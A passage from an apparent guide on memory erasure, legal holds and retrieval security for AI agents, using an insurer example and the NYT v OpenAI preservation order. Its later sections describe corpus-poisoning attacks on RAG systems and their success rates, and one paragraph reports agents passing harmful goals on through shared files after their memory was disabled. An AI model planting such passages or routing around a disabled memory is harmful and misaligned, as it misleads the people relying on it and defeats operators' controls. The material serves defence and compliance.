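The operator also has to decide what counts as a source of a memory. The cautious rule is to count everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the memory, since any of it could have influenced the result. A looser rule counts only the few items that most resemble the memory. When Ameur and colleagues tested both rules on their 71 secrets, the cautious rule leaked none, while the looser rule, which counted the three closest items, leaked the subject of 13.

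The system enforces the cautious rule with encryption. It computes each derived memory's key partly from the keys of its sources, so destroying the letter's key would make the summary, the profile and the fraud team's copy unreadable at once, including in backups, without the insurer having to locate them. A separate message that repeats the same fact would remain readable.

The trouble with the cautious rule is how much it destroys. If the insurer erases a random share $p$ of its source messages, a memory written from $f$ of them has roughly this chance of remaining:

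$$(1-p)^f$$

If 1% of messages are erased, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of remaining, one based on 100 messages has a 37% chance, and the rule about plumbers' reports, based on 301 claims, has about a 5% chance. This probably erases more than the law requires, because a rule the agent would have written anyway is unlikely to be the customer's personal data. The insurer could exempt such rules after checking them, but it would then rely on its own judgement rather than on the encryption.

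The number of messages that contribute to a memory depends on how the agent takes notes. In one set-up, the model summarised whole sessions and also read its earlier summaries, so old messages continued to influence new notes. In the other, it read four messages at a time and nothing else.

| Measure, with Qwen2.5-7B as note-taker | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average source messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
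| Derived memories lost after erasing 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer quality before erasure, out of 100 | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer quality after erasure | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer quality after regenerating lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| Secrets copied word for word into memories | 60 of 71 | 68 of 71 |

Erasure takes far less work when notes are taken in small pieces, and in these tests the answers also improved. But this method copied more secrets word for word, so an operator who adopts it without tracking sources may be worse off. Existing software can also be awkward to adapt. For example, mem0 shows its note-taker the last ten messages by default, and under the cautious rule, forgetting two of six messages left only one of its 11 memories.

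Deleting derived memories may also leave some of their influence behind. Lin and colleagues cite a study of agents that learn new procedures from old ones. Removing the harmful original procedures recovered little of the agents' lost performance. Removing all the procedures derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Regenerating from the remaining sources

Regeneration restores some of the information lost through deletion. The insurer has a model rewrite the customer's profile from the renewal chat alone, so the new version can't contain anything that appeared only in her letter. In the whole-session test above, regeneration meant summarising 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one powerful graphics card.

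In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of repair matters. Their system first withdraws every affected memory so that no agent can use it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can, checks each new version, and restores a memory only once it and any rebuilt memories it relies on have passed. The insurer would regenerate the profile before sending the fraud team its copy. Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of affected entries available to agents after deletions, corrections and changes to tools. The repair system left none, though this follows from its design and the assumption that its record of sources is complete.

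Regeneration recovered much less in these experiments than in those of Ameur and colleagues. After deletions, attempting every possible repair restored 24.6% of the candidate memories in a test of tool-using agents and 5.5% in a test of long-running tasks. After corrections, the figures were 48.8% and 35.6%. The difference from Ameur and colleagues' results is probably due to the kind of memory involved. A session summary can be regenerated without one message, but a stored answer to a question about the letter can't be regenerated once the letter is deleted. Corrections are easier because the corrected record replaces the old one. An insurer should therefore expect to regenerate profiles and weekly notes, but to lose most single-source entries permanently.

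Zhao and colleagues also tried repairing only some memories, chosen by their value and cost. This restored over 90% of what full repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

The insurer can regenerate a profile only if it still has the remaining sources. If it deletes chats after 30 days but keeps profiles for years, it can't rebuild a profile in month six. A handler could quickly edit the line about the dispute by hand, but might not realize that "prefers email" also came from the letter. Keeping the chats longer would let the insurer rebuild the profile, but it would also mean holding more personal data.

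### Setting expiry dates

An expiry date removes memories that nobody asks to have erased, which will be most of them. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods, set separately for each category of data and each component of the system, but doesn't say how many days they should last.

Information can outlast its expiry date when an agent rewrites it into a new memory. Suppose every memory lasts 90 days. The agent writes the summary of the complaint on day 0 and copies the dispute into the profile on day 80. The summary expires on day 90, but the profile keeps the dispute until day 170, and another rewrite could keep it longer. To prevent this, the insurer can give each derived memory the earliest expiry date among its sources. The profile would then expire on day 90, and the insurer could regenerate it from sources that had not expired.

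Lin and colleagues describe simulations in which agents mentioned users' personal attributes, the users repeated them in their replies, and the agents stored them again. This makes it risky to restart a memory's expiry date whenever an agent uses it, since the most sensitive entry might also be the most used.

The AEPD combines expiry with what it calls sanitisation, a routine clean-up of long-term memory. The system would automatically check for harmful or inconsistent content, remove outdated and unused entries, delete passwords it no longer needs, and require users or administrators to carry out periodic clean-ups. The AEPD also lists distilling information, which produces a new derived memory, and the insurer must record that memory's sources as it would for any other.

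Expiry is easy to run, but it doesn't satisfy an erasure request, because a customer who asks on day 10 shouldn't have to wait until day 90 for the data to be deleted.

### Switching memory off

The surest way to avoid having to erase memories is not to store them. The AEPD suggests turning persistent memory off by default, or letting users turn it off, where the task allows it. An operator can also turn it off only for risky steps. The insurer's agent might remember that a customer prefers email but store nothing while it reads medical evidence. Without memory, though, customers have to repeat themselves and the agent can't learn from earlier cases.

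The regulator distinguishes this from prompting the model to ignore what it has stored. In the Ohrimenko experiments, with the conversation still in the prompt, GPT-4.1 nano answered 96% of questions about facts it had been told to remove, and GPT-5 nano answered 98.5%. With no memory at all, they answered fewer than 2%. Both are small models, and a stronger one might follow the instruction more reliably, but the data would still be stored.

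Switching off an agent's memory to stop new entries doesn't delete old ones, and the insurer should check that the setting also stops the agent from reading them. Logs continue to collect prompts even when memory is off, so the AEPD advises that components shared between several business processes, such as the language model, should not log the content of requests. An agent that can write files can also leave notes in them. In a study that Lin and colleagues cite, researchers instructed agents to pursue harmful goals and disabled their memory function, and some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

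An agent can also relearn a deleted fact. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, count searching with tools as a separate route by which forgotten information returns, but the memory and search stores in their experiments never held the forgotten facts, so the results don't measure how often this happens. If the insurer may lawfully keep the letter in a closed claims file and the agent can still open that file, the agent may write the same summary the next day. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that keeps a scrambled fingerprint of a deleted secret and blocks attempts to save it again. The filter works only on exactly the same text, so it could stop a policy number but not a reworded account of the dispute, which the insurer has to prevent by closing the file to the agent.

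## Handling orders to keep what a user has deleted

An operator is not always free to erase a letter or a memory, because a court can order it to keep possible evidence. This is known as a legal hold. The best-documented example in AI comes from the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. For part of 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

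### The May 2025 order

The Times and other news publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. To prove the second claim, they wanted the output logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI normally purged a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to stop these deletions. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would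 otherwise be ..." from then on, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

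OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined on 16 May. At a hearing on 27 May she said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected the appeal on 26 June.

At least one outsider also tried to join the case, objecting to "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties with no stake in this litigation" in a motion to intervene that OpenAI (2025) quoted in its appeal. The court denied the motion on procedural grounds, so the denial did not settle whether the objection was justified.

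### Whether deleted chats were worth keeping

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the evidence. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 16 May repeats a hypothetical she posed to OpenAI in January about a user who gets Times articles this way, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many users did that, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason.

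OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting conversations to hide what they had done, and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations that the publishers could sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data covered by the order had nothing to do with their claims. Keeping the rest meant overriding the choice to delete made by people who had confided in ChatGPT about illness, relationships or business plans. OpenAI's argument was particularly strong for the API, because customers could not ask it to delete individual logs and so could not have deleted them selectively, but Wang still kept the API logs under the order.

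A comparison of deleted and retained chats could have tested the publishers' theory. OpenAI's expert later found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million retained conversations, or 1.2 per million, and the publishers' experts found rates no higher (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* gives both sides' figures). A random sample of one million deleted chats would contain about one reproduction if the rate were the same, and about 12 if it were ten times as high. A court could therefore learn a lot from a few million deleted chats and let the operator erase the rest.

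Wang endorsed a sampling exercise at the May hearing, but she left the full order in place while it ran. The publishers later described the results in a court filing, but those results are redacted in the public version.

### From keeping logs to handing them over

The continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, lets OpenAI go back to deleting new data but requires it to keep what it had already set aside. It excludes chats from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. But OpenAI must also go on preserving logs from accounts linked to almost 90 listed web domains, wherever the requests come from. The agreement sets no date for destroying the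 stored data.

In a separate dispute over access to the logs, the publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, then resisted handing over the whole sample. Wang's *Order* of 7 November 2025 required OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

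This sample of 20 million conversations runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. People often confuse it with the deleted conversations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the data held under the May order "at this time".

Removing identifying details also led to a dispute. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, the first version OpenAI produced, on 15 December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. That averages about 950 per conversation across all 20 million. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for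 OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The sanctions motion, filed on 9 July 2026, alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace over a million conversations in the sample as a result. It also alleges that OpenAI had tools for finding the publishers' articles in its logs while telling the court it did not. If it did, OpenAI might have been able to keep only the relevant deleted chats rather than everyone's. OpenAI had earlier denied destroying data in response to the litigation, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations.

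The publishers want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. So an operator that deletes too much may lose the chance to argue about what the missing records contained. The motion was still pending in September 2026, when both sides asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. He had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

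### Whether a foreign order justifies refusing erasure

Suppose American policyholders sue the insurer in New York, alleging that its assistant wrongly refuses water-damage claims. The court orders the insurer to keep every complaint about such refusals. The customer, who lives in the EU, then asks the insurer to delete her letter.

Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR exempts data from erasure when a controller needs it to comply with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from "Union or Member State law". A New York court order does not meet that condition by itself. An order from a court in the controller's own member state normally would, and so would a national statute requiring the controller to keep certain logs.

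Article 17(3)(e) is a more promising ground. It covers processing necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", without restricting where the claim is heard. Article 49(1)(e) uses the same words to allow some transfers of data outside the EU, which suggests that foreign lawsuits can count. The insurer could probably keep the letter on this ground, because it concerns the kind of refusal that the court is examining.

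A foreign order still doesn't automatically satisfy (e), because the limit in (b) would then mean very little. The insurer has to show that keeping the particular record is necessary for the claim, which would be hard to do for a deleted chat about renewing a car policy.

The OpenAI order is a harder case because it covered everyone. With about one reproduction per million chats, any one European's deleted conversation is hard to call necessary. The publishers could answer that a fair sample requires the whole collection, including irrelevant chats. But once the sample exists, that reason no longer applies to the chats left out. In its notice to users, OpenAI said it was complying because it had to follow the law, but it didn't name a GDPR exception. The October agreement excluded European chats with no stated reason, so it doesn't resolve the question either.

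Keeping a record and sending it to New York are also separate steps under the GDPR. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment requiring transfer or disclosure is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the GDPR's other grounds for transfer remain available. The insurer can obey an order to preserve the letter by storing it in the EU, and assess any later demand to hand it over separately.

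### Keeping a record without using it

Even if the insurer may keep the letter for the lawsuit, its claims handlers don't need to find it through the assistant. The middle course is restriction of processing, in which the insurer stores the letter but doesn't use it in ordinary work.

Article 18 gives people a right to restrict processing in four situations: when they dispute the data's accuracy, when the processing is unlawful and they prefer restriction to erasure, when they need the data for their own legal claim, and while the controller is considering their objection. A hold for somebody else's lawsuit isn't on the list, so the customer may have no right to restriction under Article 18. Article 17 should give her much the same result, because its legal-claims exception covers only the processing that the claim requires.

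In either case, the insurer can sensibly follow Article 18(2), which allows a controller to store restricted data but to use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for important public interests. Recital 67 suggests moving the data to another system or making it unavailable to users. For automated systems, it recommends technical measures that prevent further processing and changes.

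Soft deletion works for a short restriction but not for a long lawsuit, because an engineer could restore the chunks by mistake, and the next compaction would destroy the evidence. The insurer should copy the held material into a sealed archive, check that the copy is complete and readable, and only then erase the material from the live system.

| Where the letter appears | In the live system | In the sealed archive |
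|---|---|---|
| Six chunks and their embeddings | Delete and compact | The letter's text, plus the embeddings if the order covers how searches worked |
| Summary, profile and fraud team's copy | Delete or regenerate without the letter | The old versions, if the order covers them |
| Two cached answers | Clear | The questions and answers, if relevant |
| Log lines quoting the letter | Remove the quoted text | The original lines, if relevant |
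| Nightly backups | Let them expire | Nothing further, once the archive copy has passed its check |

Ordinary clean-up continues until someone stops it. If the court order arrives on day 20 of the earlier deletion example, the letter is gone from the live database but remains in 17 backups. An engineer can restore one of them on a separate machine, extract the letter and let all 17 expire on schedule. Freezing whole backups would also preserve the data of thousands of unrelated customers. The publishers' motion cites US case law under which a party to a lawsuit must suspend routine destruction of relevant documents, so the insurer shouldn't wait for an order.

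If the customer's data is encrypted with its own key, destroying that key to erase her records would also destroy the evidence. The insurer can re-encrypt the relevant records with a new key held by its legal team, test that the new key works, then destroy the old one. This makes her other records in the backups unreadable while keeping the archive available to the court.

The archive should not share a search index or login with the assistant, and engineers should exclude it from training and testing data. OpenAI says it stored its held chats in a separate secure system, open only to a small, audited legal and security team. The insurer also needs a list of what it holds, with each item's date, source, country and the order that covers it. Without the country, the insurer couldn't carry out a partial release like the one for European chats. Compressed files that nobody can search are of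 little use, and the publishers complain that OpenAI reduced tens of billions of logs to that state.

An engineer can check that the letter no longer influences answers by repeating the questions that used to retrieve it and looking for its chunk numbers in the search log. The engineer should also inspect the memories loaded into the prompt, since an old profile could introduce the dispute into an answer without any search. The import program has to skip held documents in the claims folder.

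Someone has to be responsible for the hold and review it on fixed dates, because courts can narrow or end these orders. When the insurer no longer needs the letter for the case, it should erase the archive copy without waiting for the customer to ask again. It should also ask its lawyers and the other side's lawyers to return or destroy any copies they received, as far as the court allows.

### What to tell the person

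If the insurer refuses any part of an erasure request, Article 12(4) requires it to tell the person why within one month, and that they can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The reply "your letter has been deleted" would be false. The insurer could write: "We have removed your letter from our claims assistant, which no longer uses it. We are keeping one copy for a lawsuit in New York. Only our legal team can open it, and we will erase it when the case no longer requires it."

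The insurer should check each part of that reply before sending it. If compaction won't run until day 7, for example, the insurer should say that removal is under way and give a date. It should also say whether the other side's lawyers may receive the letter and, if so, whether her name will be removed first.

If an order covers all users, the operator should also publish a notice and change the delete button. OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June 2025, 23 days after the order. Before typing something private, people need to know that deletion may not work as usual. While the hold lasts, the button could say "Remove from my account" and link to an explanation of what the operator keeps and why.

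In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, argued that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That is a fair criticism of keeping chats indefinitely by default, though users do want their chat history. It doesn't answer the objection to the May order, which applied to conversations people had decided not to keep.

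## Controlling what enters a retrieval index

Erasure and legal holds apply to records the insurer has already accepted. The insurer also has to decide what to accept, because the assistant may repeat whatever its search fetches. An attacker who can get a document into the index can plant a passage that makes the assistant answer a particular question with a wrong answer the attacker chose. Security researchers call this corpus poisoning.

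### What a planted passage has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search must fetch it for the target question, and once it is in the prompt, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Suppose a policyholder wants the assistant to tell claims staff that his policy covers flood damage. An accurate letter about floods might reach the prompt but would not change the answer, while a false statement about floods in the middle of a letter about car insurance might never be retrieved.

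Zou and colleagues tested texts that met one condition or both. They used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of search-engine queries, and a store of about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. They planted five passages for each question, and the system fetched five passages for Google's PaLM 2 to use in its answer.

| What the planted texts did | Planted share of the fetched passages | Attacker's answer given |
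|---|---|---|
| Resembled the question but made no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Made the false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On two other collections of questions, the full attack succeeded 99% and 91% of the time, even though the attacker could neither read the store nor query the model. These results are for 2023 models, though, and the set-up favoured the attack because planted passages filled nearly the whole prompt, leaving almost no genuine evidence against them. When the system fetched more than five passages, the extra ones were genuine and the attack succeeded less often.

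### How the attack does on newer systems

The same attack was weaker in later tests. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 11% after they added to the store more texts containing the right answers, because the planted passages had to compete for places in the prompt. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, a newer attack that plants a single text for each question. One version of it still succeeded half the time in the enlarged store.

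The insurer's store probably has dozens of passages explaining cover for burst pipes, but it may have only one giving the date a particular customer reported her leak. A planted passage about that date would compete with few others.

Ordinary processing can also make attacks less successful. Many systems cut documents into chunks and then use a reranker, a second model that scores the fetched chunks more carefully and keeps the best. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that with both steps in place, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13% with GPT-4o and from 86% to 12% with Qwen3-Max. The researchers then designed an attack with those steps in mind, and it succeeded 92% and 94% of the time, so an operator can't rely on chunking and reranking to stop an attacker who expects them.

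The way researchers count successes may inflate all these figures. In the test of GPT-4o without a reranker, Nie and colleagues report that 88% of responses matched the attacker's answer and 33% contained the correct one. If both percentages cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers, and some of those may have mentioned the false one only to reject it.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested this on the small open model Llama-3-8B. When one of the five passages retrieved was planted, 60 of 100 answers contained the attacker's false claim, compared with 17 when nothing was planted. A second AI model judged that 35 of the 100 answers endorsed the claim and was unsure about nine more. With five planted passages, 96 answers contained the claim. A much larger Llama model did hardly better, with 57 answers containing the claim after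 one planted passage and 95 after five.

Recent models are vulnerable to these attacks, but the size of the risk depends on the system. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared attacks on eight models from four vendors in *DenialRAG* and found that the most effective attack varied by model. An insurer therefore can't learn much about its own risk from a success rate measured on someone else's assistant.

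### Admitting known sources

The most direct defence is to keep the passage out of the index. The Datenschutzkonferenz advises operators not to use documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. It gives this advice in a discussion of transparency, but the advice works equally well as a security rule. The regulators also want operators to check that outside material is lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and they say that live web search regularly fails to meet these requirements.

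A known source can still be dishonest. The insurer has to accept letters from its customers, some of whom would profit from a wrong answer. Zou and colleagues also point out that an insider can plant text in a company's private store. So it makes sense to decide which questions each source may be used to answer, as well as whether to admit it.

| Source | Who could plant a passage | What the assistant may use it for |
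|---|---|---|
| Policy wordings | Staff who can publish them | Questions about cover |
| Customer letters | The customer, or someone posing as her | What that customer told the insurer |
| Plumbers' reports | The plumber | The damage at one property |
| Web pages | Almost anyone | Nothing, until an employee has checked and loaded the page |

The insurer can enforce this with separate indexes, so that the assistant searches only the policy wordings when it answers a question about cover. A false statement about flood cover in a customer's letter then fails the retrieval condition, however well the customer wrote it. The assistant needs an extra step to answer a question that involves both the letter and the policy. It can search each index separately and label the passages in the prompt by source.

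### Recording provenance at entry

These rules work only if the system can trace each chunk to its source. When the insurer loads a document, its software should record who supplied it, when and through which channel, and which employee approved it, then copy that record to every chunk.

The software should take these details from the insurer's own login and mail systems, because a letterhead, author field or date inside a file can be forged. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls all of a document's text and everything the document declares about itself, which is sensible for anything that arrives from outside.

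Provenance can also influence the search. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey, describes a retrieval-stage defence called RAGRank that adds the authority of a source to its search score. With a similar method, the insurer could rank an approved policy clause above a letter that resembles the question slightly more. The provenance record will also help staff trace a planted passage later. But it can't show that a document is true, and someone who steals an employee's login will produce records that look normal.

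### Screening for suspicious text

Screening software checks the wording of passages, or the position of their embeddings relative to others, for signs that they were planted. It can run when a document enters the store, but most published methods run later, on the passages retrieved for a particular question. At that point the software can compare each passage with the question and the other retrieved passages.

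The operator has to set a threshold for blocking documents. A stricter threshold blocks more planted documents but also more legitimate ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold used.

The tests were also often too easy. In at least eight of the 21 evaluations, the planted passages contained a giveaway that PoisonedRAG's software adds automatically. When Kumar and Sahaym removed only this giveaway, the search still fetched 93% of the planted passages, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%. In another evaluation, every clean passage was 100 words long and the planted ones had 119 to 162, so a program that counted words could separate them almost perfectly.

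Another common method flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, on the assumption that attackers' sentences read unnaturally. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, which are fluent prose.

DRS, a method that can screen documents before anyone asks a question, flags too many clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym set it to flag 1% of clean documents, and it flagged 10.3%. At that rate, an insurer that loads 1,000 clean letters a week would have about 103 to review by hand instead of ten. Staff who face that many false alarms may start approving letters without reading them.

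Some detectors look for an odd pattern in the search scores of the fetched passages. On the questions that Dahal and Xiong used with Llama-3-8B, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 cases in which one planted passage had produced the attacker's answer. They caught none of the 96 cases with five planted passages, probably because one planted passage stands out from four genuine ones, while five look like one another. On Natural Questions, the same detectors caught only about half the cases even with one planted passage.

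Screening is still worth running to catch duplicates and crude attacks, and it can help set the order in which an employee reads documents. The evidence doesn't support letting a filter alone determine what enters an index that staff use to settle claims.

### Limiting what one source can supply

PoisonedRAG worked best when planted passages filled the prompt, and an operator can prevent that by capping the number of passages accepted from each outside sender. If the assistant fetches ten passages and the cap is two, a policyholder who sends 50 letters still gets only two places. The cap also keeps the planted passages in the minority, where the score detectors may detect them.

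The cap has to apply to each person rather than each file or email address, because an attacker with five accounts could fill all ten places. Kumar and Sahaym note that the system that verifies identities has to provide the protection against invented ones, so the insurer might count only senders it has matched to a policy. It should exempt its own policy wordings from the cap, because a correct answer may need four clauses from the same document.

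A cap reduces the number of planted passages, but one can be enough. When Dahal and Xiong repeated the 60 successful cases with Llama-3-8B, giving the model only the planted passage, they got the attacker's answer again in 57.

### Reading passages separately and combining the answers

Ordinary RAG puts all the passages in one prompt, where a planted passage can contradict the others or contain an instruction to ignore them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

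Suppose the assistant fetches ten passages to decide whether a policy covers burst pipes, and two are poisoned. Each passage produces one vote, so the attacker can corrupt at most two of the ten. If the other eight passages produce six votes for "yes", one for "no" and one for "I don't know", the attacker's two votes for "no" still leave "yes" ahead by six to three. If those eight passages instead produce four votes for "yes", three for "no" and one for "I don't know", the attacker wins by five to four.

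In general, the honest majority is safe if

$$a-b>p$$

where *a* is the number of honest votes for the leading answer, *b* the number for the runner-up and *p* the number of poisoned passages. In the first case the lead is 5, which is more than 2. In the second it is 1. The calculation uses the eight honest passages that remain, since the planted ones have pushed two others out of the top ten.

When the condition holds, the result is guaranteed whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. Very few security measures for language models come with such a proof. But the proof assumes that honest passages with useful information outnumber the planted ones. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were poisoned. In a private store, it can fail with far fewer. If only one honest passage gives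 the date of the customer's leak, the other seven honest passages produce "I don't know", and two planted passages outvote it two to one.

Votes are easy to count for yes-or-no questions but harder for free text, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords that enough answers share. The table gives results for ten passages. "Guaranteed" means the result holds whatever an attacker puts in one of them.

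| Task and model | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, Mistral-7B | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Short biographies, Mistral-7B (score out of 100) | 78.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

RobustRAG loses little accuracy on short answers but much more on longer text, because its keywords leave out detail. A version that combines the model's predictions word by word scored 71.2 on the biographies, but lost seven percentage points on the news questions. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Even where it lost little accuracy, its guarantee covered only about half of the questions it answered correctly.

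The insurer faces a more serious difficulty when an answer depends on two passages together, such as clause 4 and the burst-pipe exception in clause 19. A model given only clause 4 will answer that the policy doesn't cover the claim, and one given only clause 19 may not be able to determine what the exception applies to. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

Dahal and Xiong's results suggest that this matters in practice. They adapted RobustRAG's keyword version and tested it with one planted passage among five. On Natural Questions, it cut the number of answers containing the attacker's claim from 64 to 42. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, it removed the claim from 15 answers and introduced it in 15 others. They also ran 200 Natural Questions queries with nothing planted. Of the 92 that ordinary RAG had answered correctly, 56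 stayed correct, 17 became wrong, and the judge model gave no clear result for the other 19. Their adaptation isn't an exact copy of the original, and the judge was less reliable on correctness than on endorsement, but the loss of accuracy looks greater than Xiang and colleagues found.

The operator can have the model read passages in small groups instead of one at a time. With groups of three, RobustRAG's word-by-word version recovered all seven points on the news questions. But ten passages make only four groups, so two planted passages could corrupt half the votes.

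*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a successor from some of the same researchers, uses the separate answers only to choose which passages to trust. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the method keeps the largest set of passages whose answers all agree. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. The language model then reads the chosen passages together, which avoids the loss of detail that comes from using keywords. The proof covers cases in which at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes.

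Preferring higher-ranked passages makes sense in web search, where search companies have spent two decades learning to demote manipulated pages. An ordinary vector index ranks passages only by their similarity to the question, which a poisoner tries to increase. The preference would help the insurer only if the insurer ranked passages by the authority of their source.

The contradiction check can also remove clean passages. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, their version dropped 42% of them and took more than seven seconds per question on a desktop processor. The check could easily treat clause 4 and clause 19 as contradictory and discard the exception that decides the claim. *RAGSentinel* (2026) and *PRA-RAG* (2026) propose other ways of combining evidence with provable guarantees.

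Adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence is not a reliable substitute for these controls. When Dahal and Xiong added such a line in a test with one planted passage, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

### What the law requires when no defence is complete

Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR requires "appropriate security of the personal data", which includes protecting its integrity. Under Article 32, both controllers and processors must choose security measures that suit the risk to people, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the kind of processing. The article also mentions the integrity of the systems and regular testing of the measures.

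A planted letter can therefore raise an Article 32 problem even if nobody has altered an existing record. If it leads the assistant to report that a customer missed a deadline, the integrity of the system that processes her data is compromised. The Datenschutzkonferenz says operators must account for poisoning attacks on the data in a RAG store, citing PoisonedRAG. It also thinks operators can usually protect the integrity of data better in such a store than in a language model alone.

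The EU AI Act mentions data poisoning in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under their own name. In insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant for home insurance claims probably falls outside it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a provider should check which date now applies.

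Article 15 can apply to passages planted in a retrieval store, because it covers inputs designed to make a model err, and a fetched passage enters the model as part of its input. The article's description of data poisoning doesn't cover the store, since it refers to manipulation of the training data. But a provider of a high-risk system would still be taking a risk if it protected the training data and not the store.

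Neither law requires a perfect defence. The Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, December 2023) that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so the insurer needs a record of the attacks it considered, the measures it chose and its reasons for rejecting others.

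The appropriate controls depend on the harm a wrong answer can do. Approved sources and a provenance record may be enough for an assistant that answers questions about brochures. If staff use the assistant to refuse claims, the insurer should also separate its indexes, limit what outside senders can supply and have a handler read the relevant clauses in the original policy before refusing. The insurer could reasonably decide against RobustRAG because many of its questions depend on two clauses. It would struggle to justify letting unverified uploads go straight into the index used to decide questions of cover, since a separate index is inexpensive.

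The insurer can test its choices by planting harmless dummy passages in a copy of the store. It should count how often the search fetches them and how often the assistant adopts their claims, and also how many honest documents the defences block and how many correct answers they spoil. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because

$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$$

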